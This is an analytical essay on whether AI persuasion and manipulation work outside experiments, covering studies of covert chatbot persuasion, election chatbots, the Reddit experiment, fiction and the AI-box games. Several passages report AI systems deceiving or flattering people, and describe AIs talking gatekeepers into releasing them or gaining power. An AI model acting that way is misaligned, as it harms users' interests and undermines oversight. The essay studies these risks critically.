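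Competition may increase the pressure to manipulate. Batu El and James Zou, in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with nearly three times as much disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. As in the study by Williams and colleagues, the audiences were language models, which may be easier to fool than people, or may be fooled by different things.

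The flattering GPT-4o update is still the clearest example from a real product, and it suggests that the tendency seen in simulations is real. But the update flattered people quite indiscriminately, which is why they noticed so quickly. Nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable users. Public complaints would probably not reveal such targeting, since most people would never see it.

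### How far honesty pays

The claim that honesty is the better strategy in the long run is most convincing for a company like Google or Pandora, whose customers use the product for years, can tell when it gets worse and can easily switch to another. Similar reasoning applies to chatbots that help people write software, because users soon discover bad advice when the program doesn't work. The claim is less convincing for chatbots that advise people on their marriage or their savings, because users may not learn for years whether the advice was good, and may never know what would have happened otherwise.

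A company can also act dishonestly even when it has good long-run reasons for honesty. Pandora needed 21 months to see the full harm its adverts did to its business, while OpenAI had less than three months to meet its goal of 5% more daily users. Managers with such a target will tend to choose whatever raises the number in time, and most tests of a new model end long before any loss of trust would appear in the data.

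Finally, the formula includes only the manipulator's losses. If a chatbot talks someone into a ruinous investment, the company may lose a $20 subscription while the user loses a house. Honesty can therefore be much better for everyone overall but less profitable for the company, unless courts or regulators make the company pay for the harm.

A company that makes a companion app could measure much of this directly by randomly assigning new users to receive neutral or manipulative goodbyes, then comparing how many in each group were still paying a year later. Researchers would struggle to get ethical approval for such an experiment. Companies don't need that approval to compare versions of their own products, so some may already know the answer, but a company that found manipulation profitable would have little reason to publish the result.

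## Do experimental effects carry over to ordinary life?

AI persuasion probably has a much smaller effect in ordinary life than in experiments, mainly because few people have a long persuasive conversation with a chatbot unless someone pays them to. The gap could narrow as more people ask chatbots for advice on their own initiative, especially just before an election. Campaigns already use chatbots to persuade voters, but hardly anyone has measured the results.

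### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. Researchers avoid the attention problem by paying people to take part in experiments. Participants also rarely hear from the other side, and the acts researchers measure, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus, take little effort or money.

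Velez and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how much this matters. They built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones, such as web search and voice, and let registered voters get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. With one group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but it could raise the subject at most once per conversation and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and after eight weeks one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

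Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

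One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then gave everyone an economics news story and suggested topics of conversation, which raised the share to 60% by the end. They had chosen basic income partly because it is relevant to many everyday subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

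But even among people the hidden arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in these conversations, compared with 212 in the open ones, and brief mentions evidently persuade people much less than sustained arguments do.

The tenfold gap somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. A company could also train a model to persuade more forcefully, but participants rated even this restrained version as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

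### The price of a conversation

A campaign has a harder task than a company with a popular chatbot, because it first has to get people to talk to its chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what this costs by running an ad on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

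In a survey experiment, the same researchers had found that a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower, in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, and that about 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher did equally well. Using the 5-point figure, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48–74 per person persuaded, depending on how the campaign recruits people, compared with $100 for video ads.

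These figures don't show that chatbots are cheaper. The researchers assumed that an ad in ordinary life keeps only 1% of the effect it has in a survey, the lowest estimate among 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate, 14%, would cut the cost of ads to about $7. They also assumed that chatbots keep their full effect, although people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did.

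Velez and colleagues' results also suggest that paid survey participants are easier to persuade than registered voters. Before the main experiment, they tested two models on paid participants, and a conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. They later found a shift of 0.36 among registered voters.

### How reach, effect and retention combine

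In a hypothetical campaign, a chatbot contacts 1,000,000 people and 2% of them, or 20,000, complete a conversation. The conversation raises support for the candidate by 10 percentage points in this group, which moves 2,000 people. If 15% of the effect remains on election day, about as much as remained after ten months in the longest follow-up, 300 of them are still persuaded:

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 300

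Doubling any of these numbers doubles the result, so the number that varies most in practice matters most. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Input | Low value | High value | People still persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who complete a conversation | 0.1% | 10% | 15 to 1,500 |
| Immediate effect | 4 points | 20 points | 120 to 600 |
| Retention | 15% | 100% | 300 to 2,000 |

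The share who complete a conversation varies a hundredfold, compared with five- and sevenfold for the other two. The low value is close to the share of invited voters who joined Velez and colleagues' study (4,423 out of 4.97 million), although the study required a much longer commitment than one chat. The high value is the highest reply rate that vendors of AI campaign texts claim, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, and many people who reply don't go on to have a conversation. Vendors also claim that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000–30,000 conversations, or about 1%.

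The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about digital content in general. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than usual, but hardly any is tens of times more persuasive.

Retention matters less than it may seem, because a campaign can contact people just before they vote.

Even 300 people in a million changing their votes could decide a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If 300 of his voters there had switched to Al Gore, the margin would have shifted by 600, enough to reverse the result. Few elections are that close, though, and campaigns can't know in advance which ones will be.

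By the same arithmetic, a popular chatbot is more worrying than a campaign's chatbot, because the company behind it already has an audience. A covert shift of 1 point would move 10,000 people for every million users, over 30 times as many as in the example. That is a reason to take Velez and colleagues' small effect seriously. But their confidence interval for the 1-point shift runs from −1.6 to 3.7, and they expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer opinions.

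### Resistance and rival messages

Averages from experiments also hide how people react to a chatbot. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticise the field for reducing persuasion to short-term changes in survey answers. They argue that persuasion also depends on people's beliefs about what a chatbot is, how it works and whose interests it serves, which most experiments don't measure.

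Their evidence comes from the transcripts of the 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories. Some participants, especially those most invested in a theory, dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

Some participants resisted, but this doesn't undermine the experiment's main result, since the average already includes them. The criticism about short-term measurement also doesn't apply well to this experiment, because the effect lasted for two months. But resistance would probably matter more in ordinary life, because someone at home who thinks the chatbot is naive can close the window, while a paid participant usually finishes the conversation anyway.

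Knowing that an argument comes from an AI doesn't seem to make people resist it. Chen and colleagues had some chatbots pose as human and others identify themselves as AI, and found no difference in their effect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive. However, their AI competed with strangers, and they say it may have less of an advantage over a friend or a family doctor.

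Rival messages are a bigger gap in the evidence. If two parties run equally persuasive chatbots that reach the same voters, much of the effect on the result should cancel out. The evidence from human canvassing is mixed, since its effects held up well against opposing arguments in Miami but poorly in the study of jail policy. Voters who have already heard a lot from both sides may also be harder to persuade. According to The Spokesman-Review, roughly one in ten voters in the Canadian and Polish experiments switched to the candidate the chatbot supported, compared with one in 25 in the contest between Trump and Harris.

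An AI conversation may also replace another kind of persuasion. If a campaign replaced its professional canvassers with the AI from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each conversation would be only about 6 points more persuasive than before, though the campaign could afford many more of them.

### Chatbots against campaign ads

The main experimental reply to the sceptics is that chatbots now persuade people more than the advertisements campaigns spend so much money on. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. On college tuition for undocumented immigrants, an ad of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four of the models raised it by an average of 20.3 points. All four models beat the ad, with Claude Sonnet 4 the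 most persuasive and Grok 4 the least.

That is the study's only randomised comparison with an ad. On the minimum wage, a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page instead of the ad, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the participants. The result was 5.9 points for the ad and 13.6 for the chatbots. They compared the three newest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, only with a control group.

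The researchers conclude that improvements in the models made them more persuasive, since chatbots had done no better than ads or the teacher's video in the 2025 study. But the chatbots in the newer study also had different instructions and wrote more than twice as much, which may explain part of the difference. Reading 614 words takes several times as long as watching a 30-second ad, so the ad may have been at least as persuasive per minute.

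Surveys measured all these effects immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether the chatbots' advantage lasts. And an ad that interrupts a television programme reaches people who would never reply to a chatbot.

Results don't always carry over even from one experiment to another. In the British research on 707 issues, telling a model to provide information made it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. The instruction made the Claude models and Grok 4 more persuasive but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 considerably less persuasive.

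### Advice that people ask for

Many people already consult chatbots without being paid to. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters ask a chatbot to decide how they should vote.

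People rarely ask Claude how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations from a week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

By Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, ten times the share in September, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as a candidate's position, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures.

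This weakens the sceptics' case in one important respect. People consult chatbots most just before they vote, when the influence has little time to fade. They ask for the most guidance in contests where they probably know least and hear least from rival sources. An eight-week average can't show what a biased chatbot would do in those conditions. But the figures don't show that Claude changed anyone's vote, since Anthropic counted what people asked, not what they did afterwards.

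Repeated use could also renew an effect that would otherwise fade. In a made-up example, a weekly conversation moves someone's opinion by 1 point, and half of any effect disappears before the next conversation. The effect straight after each conversation approaches

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points

and falls back to 1 point a week later. The influence lasts as long as the conversations continue, but it doesn't keep growing.

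Velez and colleagues found no clear sign in seven weekly surveys that repeated influence accumulates. Accumulation is often assumed, and *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), which set out to test it, describes it as the generally accepted view of partisan media. In the Velez study, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the past week. That would fit an effect that each mention briefly renews, but people partly selected themselves into these groups by what they chose to discuss.

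### Campaign chatbots and influence operations

Before Wisconsin's 2026 state Supreme Court election, a chatbot texted voters identified as undecided and offered to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that two organisations created it to help her, and she won. Her victory is not evidence that the chatbot worked, because nobody knows how she would have done without it.

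A growing number of campaigns used similar chatbots in the 2026 midterms, some of them to change voters' minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, but the number of conversations doesn't measure how many votes changed.

Other campaigns try to influence what ordinary chatbots tell voters. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over this. His team built a tool for campaigns, so his remark is best treated as a vendor's claim. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* includes an estimate that chatbots get 650,000 political questions a week, which warrants similar caution because a public relations firm commissioned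 it from an AI-marketing company.

For influence operations, in which a government or other group secretly tries to sway opinion, most of the new evidence is about what AI can do. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of whether its models could carry out such operations. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place, but two models completed more than half the tasks without them, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes a report that several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. None of this shows that an operation reached many voters or changed their minds.

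Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful link between Americans' exposure to Russian propaganda accounts on Twitter during the 2016 election and changes in their attitudes or voting. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. AI could make such messages cheaper and more convincing, but that alone wouldn't expose more undecided voters to them.

### The Reddit experiment

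*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on people who were neither paid nor aware of the experiment. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion for others to challenge and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers secretly posted AI-written replies there without asking the forum's users or moderators for permission. After a public outcry, they decided not to publish the full study.

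AI replies tailored to the poster's inferred age, politics and other traits earned a delta 18% of the time, and generic AI replies earned one 17% of the time. Replies from a model trained on the forum's own successful comments earned one 9% of the time, and human replies 3%.

The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies, so that comparison is weak. They generated 16 drafts for each post and used the one that another model judged best, while the human figure includes all replies, including hasty ones. A fairer comparison is with the forum's most successful regular users, and the tailored replies did better than 98% of them. But the analysis excludes more than half of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If people who had not changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's measured success rate is too high.

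The experiment shows that AI can persuade people who aren't paid to listen, but it is weaker evidence about people who haven't asked anyone to change their mind. A delta is an immediate public acknowledgement of a changed opinion, and the researchers did not check whether the change lasted or led to any action.

### What a decisive trial would measure

A decisive trial would take place during a real campaign, with rivals free to respond. Researchers would randomly assign voters to a chatbot, the campaign's usual methods or no contact. They would record how many people replied and finished a conversation, what each conversation cost, and what people did in the following weeks and months.

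Turnout is the easiest behaviour to measure, because American states keep records of who voted. *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* reports a 2023 trial by Vote Forward, an organisation that sends letters to voters. One kind of letter raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points and another by 0.1. The trial could not measure whom people voted for, because ballots are secret. To measure that, researchers would have to ask voters, or randomise whole precincts and compare the official results.

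Such a trial would also have to be very large. Suppose half of the voters would turn out anyway, 2% complete a conversation, and the conversation raises their turnout by 10 percentage points. Turnout among everyone contacted then rises by 0.2 points. Researchers would need nearly a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this.

A cheaper design would wait until people replied, then randomly assign them to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. About 400 people in each group would be enough to detect a 10-point effect, which would mean contacting 40,000 voters at a 2% completion rate. This would measure the effect on people willing to talk, and the completion rate would show how common they are.

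Neither design could ethically test manipulation in a real election, because researchers would have to deceive voters. They could test honest persuasion in the field, and compare honest and manipulative chatbots on invented products or policies. To estimate the effect of manipulation in a real election, they would then have to assume that honest and manipulative persuasion lose the same share of their effect outside the laboratory.

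## What do fiction and thought experiments show?

Fiction and thought experiments can show that lasting manipulation is conceivable, what a manipulator would need to achieve it, and how we would judge the result. They can't show how often it happens, because the author decides whether the victim gives in.

One coherent example is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible in principle. A detailed story also has to explain how the manipulation works, so readers can see which steps depend on something no real AI has, such as telepathy or control of a whole society.

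### Four stories of manipulation

| Work | What changes | What the manipulator controls | How long the influence has to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Liar!" | A few beliefs, and what people do because of them | Only its own words, though it can read minds | Until the victims learn the truth |
| *Ex Machina* | One decisive act | Its own behaviour and the power supply | A few days |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | An adult's beliefs and loyalties | Pain, food, sleep and company, and all public information | The rest of the victim's life |
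| *Brave New World* | Nothing, because the values are there from the start | Birth, upbringing, work and leisure | A lifetime, with regular upkeep |

In "Liar!", a story from 1941 that Asimov (1950) included in *I, Robot*, a mind-reading robot called Herbie has to obey a law against harming people. Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear. It tells the psychologist Susan Calvin that a younger colleague loves her, and she starts wearing make-up. It tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him, and Bogert defies the director the next day. Calvin soon learns that the colleague is getting married to someone else, and Bogert learns that the director hasn't resigned. When Bogert and the director question Herbie together, it can't answer, because any answer would hurt one of them.

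Herbie, the mind-reading robot in Isaac Asimov's "Liar!", knows exactly what each person longs to believe, but it can't control what they hear from anyone else. Lies tailored to one person are especially likely to be exposed when the victims talk to each other. A chatbot that flatters millions of people in private is less likely to be caught this way. Herbie deceives people only to avoid upsetting them, a motive also familiar from real chatbots. The lasting effect is Susan Calvin's anger. She deliberately drives Herbie mad, and telling the story still upsets her in old age.

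In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot manipulates a man into a single act. Caleb, a programmer, spends a week at his employer's remote house testing whether the robot, Ava, has a mind. Ava appears to fall in love with him and warns him not to trust the employer, Nathan. Caleb secretly reprograms the doors to open during a power cut. Nathan then reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape, but Caleb has already changed the code. Ava gets out and leaves Caleb locked inside.

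This is lock-in, because Ava would still have escaped even if Caleb's feelings had vanished a minute after he changed the code. The film is less informative about how easily this would work on other people. Nathan chose Caleb partly because he had no family or girlfriend, and designed Ava's face around Caleb's taste in pornography. Some of what Ava tells Caleb is also true. Nathan does plan to erase its memories, so Caleb has a genuine reason to help, and the feigned attachment is only part of why he does.

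In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the ruling Party tortures Winston Smith until he betrays his lover and comes to love the Party's leader, Big Brother. His torturer insists that Winston must truly believe as well as obey. After his release, Winston senses that the Party has almost stopped watching him, so fear of punishment can't fully explain his loyalty. Captors in the Korean War often made their prisoners obey but converted few of them. However, those prisoners went home to people who disagreed with the captors, while Winston returns to a country where the Party writes the newspapers and the history books. The novel doesn't show what he would have believed after a year abroad.

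In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state forms people's values from infancy, so it doesn't have to force adults to give up old ones. Nurses give babies electric shocks to make them dislike books, and loudspeakers repeat slogans to sleeping children. One character calculates that a slogan played 100 times a night, three nights a week, for four years is repeated 62,400 times. Even then the conditioning needs upkeep. Adults take a drug whenever they feel unhappy, and the government sends misfits to remote islands.

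Huxley wrote to Orwell in 1949 that rulers would eventually find conditioning more efficient than prisons. Neither *Brave New World* nor *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is evidence for or against that prediction, but surveys of Germans who grew up under the Nazis give it limited support.

### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who wanted to keep a superintelligent AI in a sealed computer. The AI would communicate only by text, and they couldn't imagine how it could talk them into releasing it. Yudkowsky offered to test this in a private chat, where he would play the AI and the other person would play a gatekeeper with the power to let it out. They had to talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refused at the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game or $20 in the second.

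Yudkowsky reported winning both games. After people offered to stake thousands of dollars, he played three more, won the first, lost the other two and stopped. The rules forbid either player to reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. His reason is that anyone who knew what had persuaded the gatekeeper could tell themselves they would have resisted it.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers were a random sample, and they were far from random. For the early games, Yudkowsky accepted only people who supported keeping AI in a box and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Later gatekeepers volunteered and put up money, and he decided when to stop playing. Because of the secrecy, no one can check whether the gatekeepers would have done the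 same with a real AI or were just willing to go along with an interesting game.

Some of the rules he wrote after the second game help the AI player. The gatekeeper has to keep talking and can't ask a friend for advice. The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs on the AI, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce that the AI has provided one. Other rules make the task harder. The AI player can't offer real bribes, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words doesn't count.

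*Levels of superpersuasion*, an essay on an online forum, objects that the gatekeepers knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and not guarding a dangerous machine, and adds that prisons hold human-level intelligences quite well. The first objection is strong because a gatekeeper who gives in releases nothing, but it is weaker for the later game that Yudkowsky won, in which giving in apparently cost the gatekeeper a lot of money. The comparison with prisons is less convincing because prisons also have walls and more than one guard.

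If the gatekeepers were sincere, the games show that some people who have firmly resolved to refuse can still be persuaded. They also suggest that people's confidence in their own resistance is a poor guide to how they will behave. They provide no evidence about lasting change, since the gatekeeper only has to give in once.

### Could an AI become a superhuman persuader?

"Superhuman persuader" could mean one that is better than the best people, or one that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. AI models already meet the first standard in text conversations, where they have beaten champion debaters and professional canvassers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported this result under the heading "Superpersuasion" and called it definitive (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*). His description is fair for the first meaning, but no experiment has shown anything close to the second.

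Yudkowsky argues that a mind which thinks faster and better than ours could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". A result in theoretical computer science gives some support to the idea that more intelligence would help. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a search for information that will change someone's decision, and proves that such information can be very hard to find but easy to accept once someone else has found it. A faster searcher should therefore find more of it. But if the search is hard enough, even a huge increase in computing power may not help much.

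An AI might also do a great deal of harm with only a modest advantage. *Slightly super persuasion will do* points out that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained control of whole countries with human abilities. An AI could back many ambitious people at once and drop the ones who failed, or concentrate on a few people with unusual power, such as the heads of AI companies. The essay also reports a friend's objection that societies notice new ways of gaining power and push back. *Levels of superpersuasion* adds that charismatic leaders owed much to their circumstances. Rasputin, for example, influenced the Russian royal family partly because they believed he could heal their sick son. The first essay answers that Lenin spent years failing before a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could wait for its chance too.

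Sceptics usually attack the idea of unlimited persuasion. *Levels of superpersuasion* quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is probably right, but a manipulator can usually use more than ten words and choose a more vulnerable target. The essay says it would be surprising if an AI could do more than match the persuasiveness of history's most charismatic leaders and tailor its approach to each of many people. It also notes that the psychologist B. F. Skinner expected behavioural science to make mass control of people common, which didn't happen.

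Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect that AI will not do much better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests, because they think humans are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. They add that in most tests, people only have to agree with a claim or give up a small bonus to charity, which many would do willingly.

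The contest with debaters and canvassers therefore doesn't refute them, since it measured opinions and donations of up to £1. The quiz experiment, in which Claude competed with paid human persuaders, is a closer test, because people who followed bad advice scored worse. Claude's deceptive advice lowered scores about twice as much as the human persuaders' did. But those persuaders had no special training, and a quiz answer matters much less than someone's savings, so the prediction remains open.

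Attention may be the firmest limit on how persuasive AI can become. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and about six replies in a typical conversation, or nearly 1,800 words. Reading that many words at an ordinary speed takes over seven minutes, about half the length of a typical 14-minute conversation. An AI that wrote twice as much would leave people no time to answer. To become much more persuasive in the same time, it would have to choose better arguments instead of adding more. Attempts to do this have added little for models that companies had already trained extensively, and making models larger hasn't helped much either.

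Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader. The debaters had chosen these proposals because they thought they could argue for them well, so people might be harder to persuade on more familiar controversies. Most of the AI's effect was gone after ten months. Existing beliefs may limit how long persuasion lasts more than how much it changes people's views at first.

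Distrust is harder to predict. Telling people that an AI wrote a message has not made the message less persuasive, but participants in the quiz became warier of Claude's wrong answers as the quiz went on. People might stop listening to an AI known for talking others into bad decisions, unless it could approach each new person without being recognised.

A reader of *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that persuasion may be harder for AI to master than mathematics, because people have been evolving to persuade each other for much longer than they have done algebra. The same history may also have made people good at resisting persuasion. AI has made great progress in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer within minutes. It takes a year to find out whether someone stays persuaded for a year, so an AI gets much less feedback for learning lasting persuasion.

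### Implanted values

Philosophers of free will have imagined manipulators with no such limits. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes Ann, a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but prefers a more relaxed life. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now wants to work all day, and when she reflects on her new values, she approves of them. The two women now think and act alike, but Mele argues that only Ann's devotion to work is her own, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control what she values.

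Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001) describes four versions of a case in which Professor Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his thoughts from moment to moment. In the second they program him at the start of his life, and in the third his family and community train him strictly as a child. In the last, Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. In every version he acts on desires that he accepts as his own. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first version and that no step from one version to the next is big enough to make him responsible. If so, nobody would be responsible in a world like the last one. Michael McKenna replies that the argument also works in reverse, because if the ordinary Plum is responsible, then so is the one the neuroscientists control.

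Whichever side of that dispute is right, manipulation that changes the values someone reasons with could produce stable behaviour without any reminders. Friends who told Beth to take a holiday wouldn't persuade her, because she would judge their advice by her new values. The examples also show that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a manipulator is still intervening. Plum does the same thing whether the neuroscientists intervene every second or stopped when he was born. Similarly, we can't tell from a social media user's behaviour alone whether their feed is still influencing them.

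These examples don't show whether anyone could do this to a real person. Mele and Pereboom stipulate that the technique works, which is legitimate because they are asking about responsibility, not neuroscience. Only Plum's upbringing relies on methods that exist, and real indoctrination has had much less uniform results. Beth's brainwashers also remove the values that would have competed with the new ones, whereas a chatbot that changes someone's mind about a tax doesn't change their other opinions, their friends or the newspaper they read. This may be one reason the change usually fades, although no experiment has tested this explanation.

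### The trouble with fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky warns against treating films such as *The Terminator* as if they were historical cases. Viewers rarely think the film is a prophecy, he writes, but still ask whether AI will lead to nuclear war as it does there. Someone who starts with that question has skipped most of the work, which is deciding which of the countless possible futures deserve attention.

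A forecaster can give several outcomes and a probability for each, but a storyteller has to choose one and fill in the details. Every added detail makes the whole story less likely, even though vivid details tend to make it feel more plausible. If a plot depends on ten independent events that each have a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all ten happening is about one in a thousand.

Writers also choose events that are exciting to watch, so they rarely show manipulation failing. In a real experiment, a chatbot slipped arguments about basic income into people's conversations for eight weeks, and hardly anyone changed their mind. If our idea of AI manipulation comes mostly from fiction, we will have seen many more successes than failures, like a scientist who reads only published studies. Yudkowsky's box games have a similar problem, because people are more likely to retell the games in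 which the AI got out.

### Do stories change beliefs for good?

Stories can also change what people believe about the real world. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) studied "transportation", the experience of being lost in a story. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in it. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

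Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested how long fiction's persuasive effects last. They randomly assigned 81 people in Germany to read either a story about a kidnapping or an unrelated story. Characters in the kidnapping story mentioned eight true claims about the world and eight false ones, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Half of the participants rated the claims straight after reading, and the other half two weeks later.

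The false claims shifted beliefs in the wrong direction by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Appel and Richter conclude that the effect grew, which is called a sleeper effect, and suggest that readers remembered the claims but forgot that they came from fiction. The evidence that the effect lasted is stronger than the evidence that it grew. Only 29 readers of the kidnapping story answered at each time, and the increase of 0.27 points has a confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. Appel and Richter's statistical test was significant because it compared false claims with true ones, and agreement with the true claims had also risen slightly.

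Later research gives little reason to expect a story's effect to grow over time. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies, nearly all about health, that compared a single story with a non-narrative message such as a brochure. Stories were slightly more persuasive both immediately (*d* = 0.14) and at follow-ups of up to six months (*d* = 0.16). They also had a slightly larger effect on behaviour at the follow-ups (*d* = 0.15), though only four studies measured this.

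These figures are differences between two kinds of message, so they don't show how much of either effect remained. Oschatz and Marker think both effects faded together, but if both had halved, the gap between them should have halved too, and it didn't. The effect of stories may therefore fade a little more slowly, though the estimates are too uncertain to be sure. The pooled studies showed no advantage for stories in changing factual beliefs, the outcome Appel and Richter measured. In the studies that used fictional stories, the advantage at follow-up was only 0.08 and not statistically significant.
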